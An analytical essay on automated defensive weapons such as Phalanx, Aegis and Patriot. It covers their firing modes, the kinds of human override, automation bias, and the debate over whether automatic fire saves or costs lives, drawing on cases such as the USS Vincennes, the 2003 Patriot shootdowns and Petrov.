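# Human override of automated weapons: does switching off automatic fire save or cost lives?

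## How automated defensive weapons work and what a human can switch off

Automated defensive weapons are guns and missile systems that can detect an approaching missile or aircraft, classify it as a threat and fire at it without a human order for each shot. Armed forces use them against attacks that leave a crew only seconds or minutes to respond. By 2015 at least 30 countries had such systems, according to the *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The weapons also have settings in which they fire only when a person gives the order. Officers can choose those settings, return to them during a fight, or override the weapon in other ways.

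In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles struck the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while the ship's automatic gun was on standby, powered but set not to fire. In July 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes ordered his crew to fire on what he took for an Iranian fighter. The missiles shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Judging either case requires knowing what the weapon system does by itself, at what points a person can intervene, and what happens if nobody does.

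### From radar echo to wreckage

Most of the evidence comes from three American systems. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles at very short range. Aegis links the radar, computers, displays and missiles of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Patriot is a US Army ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the policy group ARI, lists all three among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger each time.

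Suppose a missile is flying just above the waves, at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, towards a ship that carries the Phalanx gun. The times given here are calculated from the distances that NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, lists for each step the gun performs. The search radar, which rotates 90 times a minute, detects the missile at 10 nautical miles, about a minute before impact. Published ranges disagree, and some put detection at half that distance, which would leave thirty seconds. A sailor can also detect the missile, by eye or on a radar screen, but can stop Phalanx from detecting it only by switching off the search radar.

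A computer then tracks the missile, working out its course and speed from successive echoes and predicting where it will be. People used to do much of this work. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how US Navy gunners in the Second World War kept an aircraft in their sights by hand while the Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the distance the aircraft would travel before the shells arrived. On a modern system, nobody has to approve a track, though an operator may doubt one.

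Human knowledge matters most at the next step, identification. Crews can send an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A missing answer is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because a broken or switched-off transponder doesn't answer either. Some systems' software also compares the contact with zones based on the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. A Patriot crew that is still unsure can call up the contact's flight history or consult other sources, such as an airborne radar aircraft, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT. Phalanx skips identification. Its software does not recognise IFF replies, so it can distinguish a friendly aircraft from an enemy missile only by how they move.

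Phalanx therefore assesses threats by their motion. The software discards any contact that is moving away, could not manoeuvre to hit the ship, or has a speed outside a set range. Before any contact appears, an operator can influence what the gun will shoot at by adjusting the limits of that range by hand. Larger combat systems allow much more of this advance control. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ships' technical manuals, uses the term "doctrine management" for the function through which people enter rules that adjust and select a ship's automated reactions. When a person assesses the threat instead, they must also apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a commander may or must use force.

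The Phalanx tracking radar locks on to an incoming missile at about five miles, thirty seconds before impact, and the gun opens fire at about two miles, with twelve seconds left. The burst is most effective in the last five seconds, when the missile is within the rounds' maximum effective range of 1,490 metres. An operator who wants to approve the shot has about eighteen seconds between the lock and the moment when the gun would have fired by itself. If the missile is flying at twice the speed of sound, the operator has eight seconds.

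Patriot crews have more time. In Bertuccelli's account, a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to fire, and an assistant fires. Bertuccelli allots 20 seconds to detection, 10 to 60 to verification, and 20 to selecting a launcher and passing data to the interceptor, a total of 50 to 100 seconds. The Iraqi Al Samoud ballistic missile took three to four minutes to reach its target, but the crew has less spare time than this suggests, because Patriot can reach a ballistic missile only towards the end of its flight. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, considers such engagements too complex and too short for direct human participation.

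The last step is damage assessment. The Phalanx radar tracks both its own bullets and the target, and the gun corrects its aim until the missile vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and course as its airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat; the software can process up to six. A Phalanx operator can break off an engagement but cannot recall rounds already in the air, whereas a Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight.

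### What each mode does when nobody acts

Manufacturers, navies and armies use different names for the settings of these weapons. Here, a weapon in automatic mode fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless a human stops it. In semi-automatic mode, the system detects, tracks and recommends, but a human must order each shot. The setting that the US Navy calls "manual" on Phalanx is semi-automatic in this sense, because the computer still finds the threat and displays a recommendation to fire.

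| System and setting | What the machine does | Who must act for a shot | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, standby | Stays powered, engages nothing | Someone must select a firing mode | No shot |
| Phalanx, manual | Searches, tracks, evaluates, recommends fire | The operator fires | No shot |
| Phalanx, automatic | Runs the whole sequence, including damage assessment | Nobody; the operator may break off | The gun fires |
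| Aegis, semi-automatic | Detects, tracks, supports the choice of weapon | The crew orders the shot | No shot |
| Aegis, automatic | Engages contacts that meet preset conditions | Nobody; the crew may intervene | The ship fires |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Detects, classifies, supports the engagement | The operator authorises the launch | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Selects the target and launches | Nobody; the operator may halt or abort | The battery fires |
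| Patriot, automatic, launchers in standby | Processes the engagement but cannot launch | Someone must return a launcher to ready | No launch |

The last column matters most because semi-automatic and automatic mode differ when the operator does nothing, whether from confusion, absence or lack of time. The weapon then holds fire in semi-automatic mode, which may let a real attacker through, but fires in automatic mode, which may kill someone if it has misclassified the target. An operator with unlimited time and perfect attention could veto in automatic mode any shot they would have refused in semi-automatic mode, so both modes would produce the same shots.

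The rows for Aegis have the weakest evidence. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to describe a ship's capabilities in "manual, semiautomatic or automatic" operation, but it covers ships' combat systems in general and does not name Aegis. *AEGIS Combat System (AI)* describes an "Auto Special" mode in which the ship engages without human authorisation, but it is an anonymous, undated web page and too weak a source to establish how that mode works. ARI's statement that Aegis can engage without a trigger pull for each shot supports the distinction between the two rows, but not their details.

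The public record on Phalanx is contradictory. In November 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that although Phalanx is one of a few defensive systems that acquire targets without a person, "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Bode and Watts quote this answer, but they also cite Ministry of Defence doctrine under which Phalanx in automatic mode can destroy incoming rockets in self-defence. The minister's answer was wrong as a description of what the gun can do. It is consistent with the doctrine only if he was describing how British crews choose to operate the gun, or if he counted selecting automatic mode as the authorisation.

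Loose wording can also mislead readers about Patriot. Hawley's description makes clear that the system does not wait for a person when it is in automatic mode. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described Patriot as having "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". A reader could take this to mean that it always waits for a person.

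"Standby" also means different things on different systems. On Phalanx, it takes the whole gun out of action. Patriot crews can put the launchers in standby while the control station stays in automatic mode. Commanders did this during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because they wanted a second look before each shot. The weakness is that an order to bring the launchers to ready sounds like a preparation, but following it fires a missile if the computer already has a target.

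### Five acts that people call override

Override can mean any human act that replaces the machine's firing decision. Commentators use the word for five quite different acts: never enabling automatic mode, disabling it, vetoing a single shot, firing on human judgement, and silencing an alarm.

Never enabling automatic mode is an omission. Nobody has to give an order or make the decision at a particular moment, and responsibility is spread over everyone who could have turned the mode on. The omission may also be policy rather than neglect. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode at all. Omissions also distort the evidence. Investigators can see that a ship's gun was in standby when an attack got through, but nobody writes a report if a friendly helicopter strays close to the ship and flies on unharmed while the gun is in standby.

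Officers usually disable automatic mode in response to something, such as friendly aircraft nearby or a recent mistake. This changes every later engagement, including ones the officer did not have in mind, until someone remembers to switch the mode back on. A veto applies to one contact and leaves the weapon free to engage the next. On Phalanx, the operator must give it within seconds of the lock. CNAS notes that if a defensive weapon of this kind does not stop on command, its operators have physical access and can disable it by hand. They could hardly do so in time to save an aircraft already under fire.

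An officer can also override the machine by firing without its recommendation or against its indications. This adds an engagement, whereas the other kinds of override remove one. The Vincennes case is an example to the extent that the captain's judgement, rather than the computer's output, produced the decision to fire. Because a veto and an order to fire are both overrides but put different people at risk, it makes little sense to ask whether override in general is cautious.

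Silencing an alarm is the easiest of the five to overlook, because it leaves the weapon's mode unchanged and the person doing it may not be thinking about firing at all. A sailor may just want to stop a noise that has sounded all day for no good reason. But a crew in semi-automatic mode will order a shot only if something draws its attention to the threat, so it is less likely to fire without the alarm. A 2026 opinion article in Military Times, *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, describes a medical parallel. A radiation-therapy machine halted so often, with such uninformative error messages, that its operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator kept restarting the machine and delivered repeated overdoses. The parallel is inexact, because those operators confirmed a dangerous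 action while a silenced alarm hides the need for a protective one, but the habit forms in the same way.

### Wrongful and missed engagements

A defensive weapon can fail by firing at a friendly, civilian or otherwise unlawful target (a wrongful engagement) or by not firing at a real attacker in time (a missed engagement). A late shot counts as a missed engagement even if there were good reasons for the delay.

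With the same sensors, a stricter criterion for firing means fewer shots at harmless contacts but more missed attackers. Suppose a computer scores every contact on how closely it resembles an attack. Harmless contacts score 0 on average and attackers score 2, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The two distributions overlap because some airliners descend towards ships and some attackers fly like airliners. These numbers are invented, but any overlap produces the same trade-off.

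| Fire when the score exceeds | Attackers missed | Harmless contacts fired on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

No row has the lowest rate for both errors, but better sensors could reduce both. If they moved the attackers' centre from 2 to 3, a threshold of 1.5 would bring each error rate down to about 7 per cent.

An officer who looks at the same radar data and demands more certainty before firing raises the threshold, which will save some airliners but lose some ships. An officer who knows something the radar does not show, such as that a scheduled flight is due overhead, in effect adds a sensor and may reduce both kinds of error. In either case, waiting for the officer to decide leaves less time to stop a real attack. Much of the dispute over automatic fire is about whether officers usually have such extra information.

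The threshold that minimizes deaths depends on what share of contacts are real attackers and how many people die in each kind of error. Bertuccelli estimated that a missile Patriot failed to engage could kill thousands of people, while mistakenly shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. He suggested this difference might explain why crews kept using automatic mode even after false targets had appeared on their displays. His estimate for friendly aircraft applies to military aircraft, since an airliner can carry hundreds of people.

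### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of these weapons usually classify them by the human's role. CNAS defines a human as in the loop when the machine waits for a person to act before it continues, on the loop when the machine does not wait but a person can stop it, and out of the loop when nobody can intervene. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. US policy does not specify which of these roles a human must have. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a Pentagon requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist.

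Bode and Watts divide human control differently from CNAS, using a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking it. At the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, a person can only veto the attack within a time limit, and at the fifth, no human is involved. Bode and Watts class the third level as "on the loop", while CNAS's definition would make it "in the loop". They argue that when the system works at machine speed, an operator who must formally approve each target has no more time to think than one who can only veto. This is a fair objection about the quality of the decision, but CNAS's definition is more useful for counting deaths because it separates systems that hold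 fire if the operator freezes from those that fire anyway.

A different criticism comes from the US Army War College, where Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. On this view, whether a human is in the loop depends on where one starts tracing the process. This seems right about responsibility, and the Phalanx speed limits are a small example of people exercising control in advance. But it helps little with a contact that the people who set the limits did not foresee, because then only someone at the console can correct the error, if anyone can.

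### Automation bias and disuse

Whether that person corrects it depends partly on how much he or she trusts the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. On an air-defence console, an error of commission can lead to a wrongful engagement and an error of omission to a missed one, so too much trust in the machine can cause too little firing as well as too much.

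Disuse, the opposite failing, means ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped, often after a run of false alarms. Hawley describes a version of it in crews who supervise "too closely", trusting the system too little and denying it the freedom to act that it needs in a mass missile attack. Kahn and colleagues likewise describe a bias against automation, which they illustrate with Aegis, alongside the bias towards it that they find in Patriot units. The same crew can show both failings. Operators who silence a warning receiver because of repeated false alarms are committing disuse, and if they later take its silence as a sign that nothing is coming, they also commit an error of omission.

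The switch position alone does not justify either term. An officer who keeps a weapon out of automatic mode may be showing disuse or may understand the weapon's limits. Hawley's own early studies of Patriot supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the algorithms could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. On that view, the crews who left the mode off in the 1980s were using the system properly. Calling a decision disuse requires showing that the automation would have helped, which means working out what the weapon would have done in automatic mode.

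## The arguments for automatic fire and for a human decision

Neither side fully trusts the decision-maker it prefers. Supporters of automatic fire argue that a machine makes fewer fatal errors than a tired and frightened crew with a minute to act. Supporters of a human decision argue that a person will sometimes stop an error that a machine would keep repeating. Both sides draw on literature that is mostly about future robots fighting soldiers on land, and some of its arguments are weaker for a ship's gun shooting at missiles.

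### How much time a missile leaves

One argument for automatic fire is that nobody can decide fast enough to stop a modern missile. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a student paper at the US Naval War College, introduces it with an invented attack on the destroyer USS Nitze as it sails past a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis system needs an operator's permission to fire, and someone has turned the key of the "fire inhibit switch", which disables the missile launchers. Missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship less than five seconds after the crew hears the alarm. Montgomery, a Navy commander, concludes that American policy assumes time that crews no longer have and takes for granted "the supremacy of human judgment over machine performance".

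Arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much time real crews have. The Earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A radar 10 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 3 metres when it is about 20 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile then takes 67 seconds to reach the ship. The durations of the steps in this table are assumptions.

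| Seconds | Automatic mode | Quick crew | Slow crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Detection: confirming that the echo is real | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Reporting: telling the officer who can order fire | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Decision | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Gun reaction: turning and locking on | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Left when the gun can fire | 57 | 42 | 7 |

Phalanx would open fire 12 seconds before impact, and the quick crew is ready half a minute before that. The slow crew loses the first five seconds of firing but still gets the last five, which are the most effective. On these assumptions, a crew can stop a single subsonic missile without automatic mode if somebody notices it as soon as it clears the horizon.

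The outcome depends heavily on that proviso. If the first sighting comes at 10 kilometres, the missile is 33 seconds away. The quick crew then has eight seconds left when its gun is ready, and the missile hits the slow crew's ship 27 seconds before the gun could have fired. A missile at three times the speed of sound, or about 1,000 metres a second, crosses the full 20 kilometres in 20 seconds, five fewer than the quick crew needs. In automatic mode the gun would be ready 10 seconds before impact. But the missile would spend only a second and a half inside the 1,490 metres at which the rounds are effective, so even automatic fire may be too slow to stop it.

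The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the Navy investigation that Montgomery quotes. That is more than three times the flight time of the missile in the table, yet the investigating admiral still thought the decision was compressed.

One objection is that a captain who expects an attack can select automatic mode before any missile is in the air, and take an hour over the decision. The Aegis operators whom Montgomery interviewed said that a captain would do so only if the ship and crew were in mortal danger. She replies that recognising mortal danger is itself a human judgement, as open to error as any other, and that in the wrong setting "everything may look like a threat, or nothing at all". She is right, but a captain can check and reverse a choice of mode made an hour ahead, which nobody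 can do with a decision made when a missile is thirty seconds away.

Scharre, the leading advocate of a human decision, generally wants a person to authorise each engagement. His report for CNAS, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), illustrates the benefit with chess, where a person and a computer playing as a team have beaten either alone. In a footnote, he concedes that the person contributes nothing, and may introduce errors, when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. He likens this to weapons that defend against a mass attack by missiles or rockets.

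However, there is sometimes time for a person to confirm a target even when the incoming weapon has a short flight. The US Army's C-RAM guns protect bases from rockets, artillery and mortar rounds, and according to Scharre, an operator still confirms every target. The operator only has to check that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. A crew that must first work out whether a contact is hostile has a much harder decision to make in a similar time.

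### Frightened people and bad data

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Heller argued that crews often use their time badly. He says critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons coolly and does what he intends, but psychologists have found no such person. He reports that people make almost 95 per cent of their decisions by fast, intuitive rules of thumb, and that soldiers in combat probably make even more that way. These rules save time but produce systematic errors, which fear, exhaustion and confusion make worse. Heller concludes that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

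Heller tests this on an example from his opponents. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The group argued that the soldier would recognise the game, while a robot might see two armed people and a third running towards it. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die, and the boys are fifteen and carry guns that look real. To hold his fire, the recruit must read the mother's face as afraid and not angry, see that the boys are playing, infer that they are no threat, and lower his weapon before he shoots by reflex. If he fails at any of these steps, the children die. Heller accepts that people can make such judgements, but doubts that they do so reliably when lives depend on them.

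Montgomery makes a similar case about commanders, using three habits of thought that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a familiar type, or by how easily examples come to mind, and they adjust too little from their first estimate. Montgomery's example, which involves no automation, comes from Afghanistan in 2008. After a bomb hit his platoon's patrol, Lieutenant H. M. Denny authorised a helicopter to fire on some men near the blast, though he lacked the authority to do so. He later listed twelve questions he would have liked to answer first but could not have answered in time. The men turned out to be insurgents, and Denny felt this confirmed his judgement, but Montgomery thinks he was lucky.

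But a machine would not have had the answers to Denny's twelve questions either. Research on bias shows that people judge badly when information is missing. To show that a machine would do better, researchers have to test it with the same gaps in its data.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) make a similar complaint in their reply to Heller, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They accept that soldiers are biased and fallible, but object that Heller compares real soldiers with an imagined, perfectly rational machine rather than with automated systems as they perform. They cite the systems theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Their main example is Project Maven, an American programme that sifts large volumes of data to propose targets. People must still approve the targets, but an operator may approve as many as 80 in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for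 each. Schwarz and Renic add that developers often build and test such systems on small, synthetic or unsuitable data sets, and that the systems fail when conditions differ.

This criticism applies less to a ship's gun such as Phalanx, which judges contacts by their motion and does not learn what a target looks like from a collection of images. Schwarz and Renic say that AI is mainly useful for narrow, clearly defined tasks in closed surroundings, and shooting down a missile coming in low over an empty sea is closer to that than targeting a man in a crowded street. Their criticism applies more strongly in a strait with airliners overhead and friendly helicopters nearby, where the system may face conditions that its designers did not foresee.

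### A machine with no life to protect

In a 2015 article that Scharre cites, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, so Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the most hopeful case for automation. Robots might still kill civilians, but they would do good if they killed fewer than soldiers do. Citing Arkin, Scharre says that soldiers make mistakes and also commit deliberate atrocities.

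Heller argues that a machine might be more discriminating than a person. Suppose an enemy soldier puts down his weapon but may be pretending to surrender. A frightened person has reason to shoot at the first odd movement. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so in Heller's view it would "almost certainly wait longer, acquiring more relevant information, before opening fire". If the surrender is false, the army loses a machine rather than a person.

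This argument does not transfer well to the defence of a ship. A robot alone in a street can let the other side fire first, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. A ship's gun protects a crew, and waiting puts them at risk even though the gun feels no fear. The people who set the gun's firing criteria know this, so they have the same reason as a frightened gunner to prefer an early shot. Unlike the gunner, they can choose the criteria in advance, with time to argue about them, and panic during an attack does not change them.

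The machine also applies those criteria in the same way to every contact, while people vary from one watch to the next. To get this consistency, the Navy set up a working group in the 1980s on the rules that crews enter into systems such as Aegis. A central aim was to let commanders predict how a ship would respond. The rules look easy to follow: if a contact has a certain speed, course and identity, the system takes a certain action. But Montgomery cites engineers' warnings from the same decade that the rules interact. One rule may identify a contact, and a second may use that identification to determine whether the system fires. A ship could have as many as 75 rules active, and one engineer wrote in 1987 that no commander had a simple way to understand the whole set, so even a system that responds identically every time may surprise the crew.

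Consistent rules also don't protect against bad data. Montgomery notes that turbulent air and echoes from a coastline can make a radar register false contacts or miss real ones. She found that operators distrusted Aegis in automatic mode partly for this reason and partly because they didn't understand how the rules combined.

### Context that the sensors lack

One argument for a human decision is that people judge intent better than machines do. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Heller quotes, argued in 2010 that a soldier facing fighters without uniforms must infer their intentions, and that "humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot". Human Rights Watch makes the same point with its story of the toy guns.

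Heller answers that a person's intentions rarely matter under the law. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target whatever his private wishes, and a soldier who raises his hands is protected even if his captors suspect a trick. Recognising a uniform, a white flag or raised hands means identifying objects, which Heller thinks machines already do about as well as people. His evidence includes a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of clothing and other consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, roughly the human rate. Shop photographs are a poor guide to a battlefield full of smoke, so this supports him less than he suggests. He concedes that a human soldier would understand the scene better than a machine if the toy guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that reveals the game.

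An air-defence operator at sea usually sees an aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, and cannot tell from it what the pilot feels. But the operator may know other useful things, such as that an airliner is late today, that a friendly helicopter has a broken transponder, or that a ceasefire began at noon. A programmer could enter some of these facts beforehand, but only those that someone had thought of.

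Scharre gives an example of a person using such knowledge. On 17 April 1999, during the air war over Kosovo, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters suspected a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he turned the weapon into an empty field. The crew's tape later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

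The officer needed only nine seconds, which counts against the claim that such short intervals leave no room for judgement. But he had a live picture of the target, which a crew under missile attack does not. Sparing the building also put nobody on his own side in immediate danger, whereas a crew that holds its fire against a real missile may be killed.

### Doubting a result that makes no sense

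People can also reject an answer because it seems absurd, even when they cannot say what went wrong. Scharre argues that automated systems are "brittle", meaning that they perform well in the conditions their designers expected and badly outside them, and that they lack the common sense to notice the difference.

Scharre's best-known example is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 an automated warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet doctrine required Petrov, the duty officer, to report an attack to his superiors. He thought that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, suspected the new computer system, and reported a malfunction. He was right, as satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. However, Petrov rejected a warning rather than overriding a weapon. His superiors would still have had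 to decide what to do, and Scharre admits that nobody knows how they would have treated a report of a real attack. Petrov's clue, the small number of missiles, was also of little use to a ship's crew, because it makes sense to attack a frigate with a single missile.

Doubt can also do harm. Another of Scharre's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots then misread its behaviour, made a series of errors and stalled it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed when it should have been open, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.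 In both cases people took over from an automated system without understanding what it was doing.

The comparison between airliners and weapons is in one way too pessimistic about human intervention, because rescuing a stalled airliner takes skill, while an operator who doubts a target only has to hold fire. But holding fire is safe only if the target is harmless, so the value of operators' doubts depends on how often the contacts they doubt are harmless.

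### One error in every battery

Scharre's most distinctive argument is about how errors spread. He defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do from when it starts to go wrong until a person corrects it. This grows with the power of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the distance the weapon can travel and the delay before anyone steps in. Because copies of a weapon run the same software, he adds up the damage potential of every copy in use.

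He compares weapons that attack radars. HARM is a missile that a pilot launches at a known or likely radar site, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy is a munition that circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into any radar it finds. If both had the same fault and mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, HARM would attack a friendly radar only if one came into its narrow field of view during its short flight, and a pilot who saw the mistake could stop launching. Harpy would have hours to find one, and its operators might be unable to recall those already in the air. An autonomous drone with several missiles could repeat the error until it ran out.

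People make plenty of mistakes too, but Scharre argues that thousands of operators are very unlikely to misread the same situation in the same way at once, whereas identical computers can. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, the computers on all of them shut down. Testing had not revealed this problem.

Suppose that 50 batteries each meet the same unusual type of friendly aircraft once. If each crew has an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading it, the batteries will shoot down five aircraft on average, and there is practically no chance that all 50 will fire. If identical software controls all 50 batteries instead, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw that makes it fire, the average is still five. But there is now a 10 per cent chance that the batteries will shoot down all 50 aircraft, and otherwise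 they will shoot down none.

So shared software concentrates the deaths in fewer, larger accidents, but does not by itself make automatic fire deadlier on average. The concentration matters if a country could withstand losing five aircraft but not 50, or if a mass error could start a war. The average falls when someone can intervene after the first mistake, which is impossible if all 50 encounters take place within a minute. If they take place over a month, a commander who learns of the first shooting can order every battery to stop, and most of the aircraft survive. Scharre believes that operators did something like this in 2003, after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

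Crews are not fully independent, which weakens this argument. They take the same courses, look at the same displays and follow the same orders, and if they all accept whatever classification the computer gives them, they will all repeat its errors. Scharre's comparison also leaves out an advantage of shared software, which is that once engineers find the flaw, they can correct every copy. An army has to retrain its operators one by one and train replacements as they leave. Still, his point can hold even if crews are not wholly independent, because it may be enough that one of the 50 refuses to believe the screen and warns the others.

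Enemies can make the problem worse by learning what criteria a weapon applies, then feeding it false signals or provoking it into firing at the wrong thing. The consistency that commanders value makes this easier. Scharre thinks people are harder to fool this way. In his example, a soldier ordered over the radio to attack friendly forces would probably take the order for a clumsy trick.

### Someone to answer for a killing

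The last argument for a human decision is that somebody must be responsible when a weapon kills. Human Rights Watch's 2015 report *Mind the Gap* is about the lack of accountability for "killer robots". Schwarz and Renic argue that only a human being can grasp the moral weight of killing, and that the laws of war assume that a person who understands the act can take responsibility for it.

Heller thinks this misdescribes the machine. He argues that an autonomous weapon decides nothing because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and that the people who chose the rules decided to kill. Schwarz and Renic reply that whoever programs such a weapon cannot know each target it will engage, which Heller admits. They also argue that approving a general rule is a different act from deciding to kill at a particular moment.

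For defensive weapons, the decision to allow automatic fire is fairly close to the firing itself. The captain who selects automatic mode on a ship's gun is identifiable, is on board, and can check the surrounding traffic first, whereas an engineer's code may run years later in a country the engineer has never visited. A human decision also does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for the result. Montgomery observes that the authorities held no individual operator or commander accountable for the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655 or for the Patriot shootings of 2003, although people were supervising or making the decision in each case. She worries that operators who expect such protection have less reason to be careful.

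Accountability affects the number of deaths mainly through that worry. As a moral principle, it does not depend on that number, and Heller's central complaint is that someone who objects to machine killing as such would forbid it even if it led to fewer civilian deaths. People may also apply the principle inconsistently. Montgomery describes an experiment by researchers at Brown and Tufts universities, in which participants expected a robot to sacrifice one life to save several, and blamed it more than a person when it did not. If the public judges weapons the same way, it might blame a gun that failed to fire more than a sailor who hesitated.

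### The facts on which the sides differ

Apart from that principle, much of the disagreement is about facts specific to particular weapons and crews, such as whether automatic fire would have worked. A radar may not detect a missile, the ship's own structure may block the gun, and the rounds may hit too late. Aegis might therefore not have stopped the missiles that killed the crew in Montgomery's story, though the story implies that it would have if left to fire automatically.

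The sides also differ on whether people catch the machine's errors. Petrov did, but the pilots of Flight 447 caused an emergency themselves. A human check saves lives only if operators reject false targets at a higher rate than real ones. An operator who approves everything only adds delay, and one who rejects targets at random prevents some wrongful engagements but also lets through the same proportion of real attackers.

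Finally, the two sides differ on how often each kind of error occurs, and famous cases do little to settle this. Harmless contacts usually far outnumber attackers, so a low error rate can still mean many deaths. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 harmless aircraft for every attacker, and its automatic system mistakenly shoots down one harmless aircraft in 1,000. It will shoot down ten harmless aircraft for every attacker it meets. To reduce that to one, the error rate would have to fall to one in 10,000.

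## The argument that limits, training and design matter more than the switch

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error in the software that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction. They gave the correction low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. Changing modes would not have helped the soldiers, since automatic and semi-automatic fire depended on the same faulty tracking.

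Cases like this have led some writers to a third view. They think that whether automatic fire is on or off matters less than who set the weapon's limits, how well the crew understands it, and how engineers designed its software and displays. They disagree about which of these matters most. One way to test each claim is to ask whether someone who accepted it would have expected a different result from a particular crew or weapon.

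### Why supervising is harder than operating

Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that automation gives operators less to do from moment to moment but makes their job harder. They must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. The general who asked for a study of the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Because operators make few decisions, they lose track of what the system is doing, so they notice problems late and respond slowly. They also lose skills they no longer practise. The situations in which they must step in are extreme, and these are the hardest to train for in a simulator.

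If Hawley is right, a more automated weapon needs a better-trained crew. But after 1991, when the Army believed that Patriot had performed very well, it cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Instructors concentrated on rote drills that qualified people for duty, and the Army held that crews should trust the system without question. Policy required "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined, and officials thought little more than a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

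This argument has a better record of prediction than most explanations of accidents. Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 working paper, eleven years before the Patriot shootdowns, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But Hawley admits that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, but not how many or when. He had also been warning the Army against relying on automatic mode at all, so his correct prediction does not show whether the training or the switch was to blame.

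The second shootdown of 2003 makes it easier to tell the two causes apart. The launchers were in standby, so automatic fire was in effect off until an officer ordered them to ready without realising that this would fire a missile. An officer who knew the system better would probably have worded the order differently.

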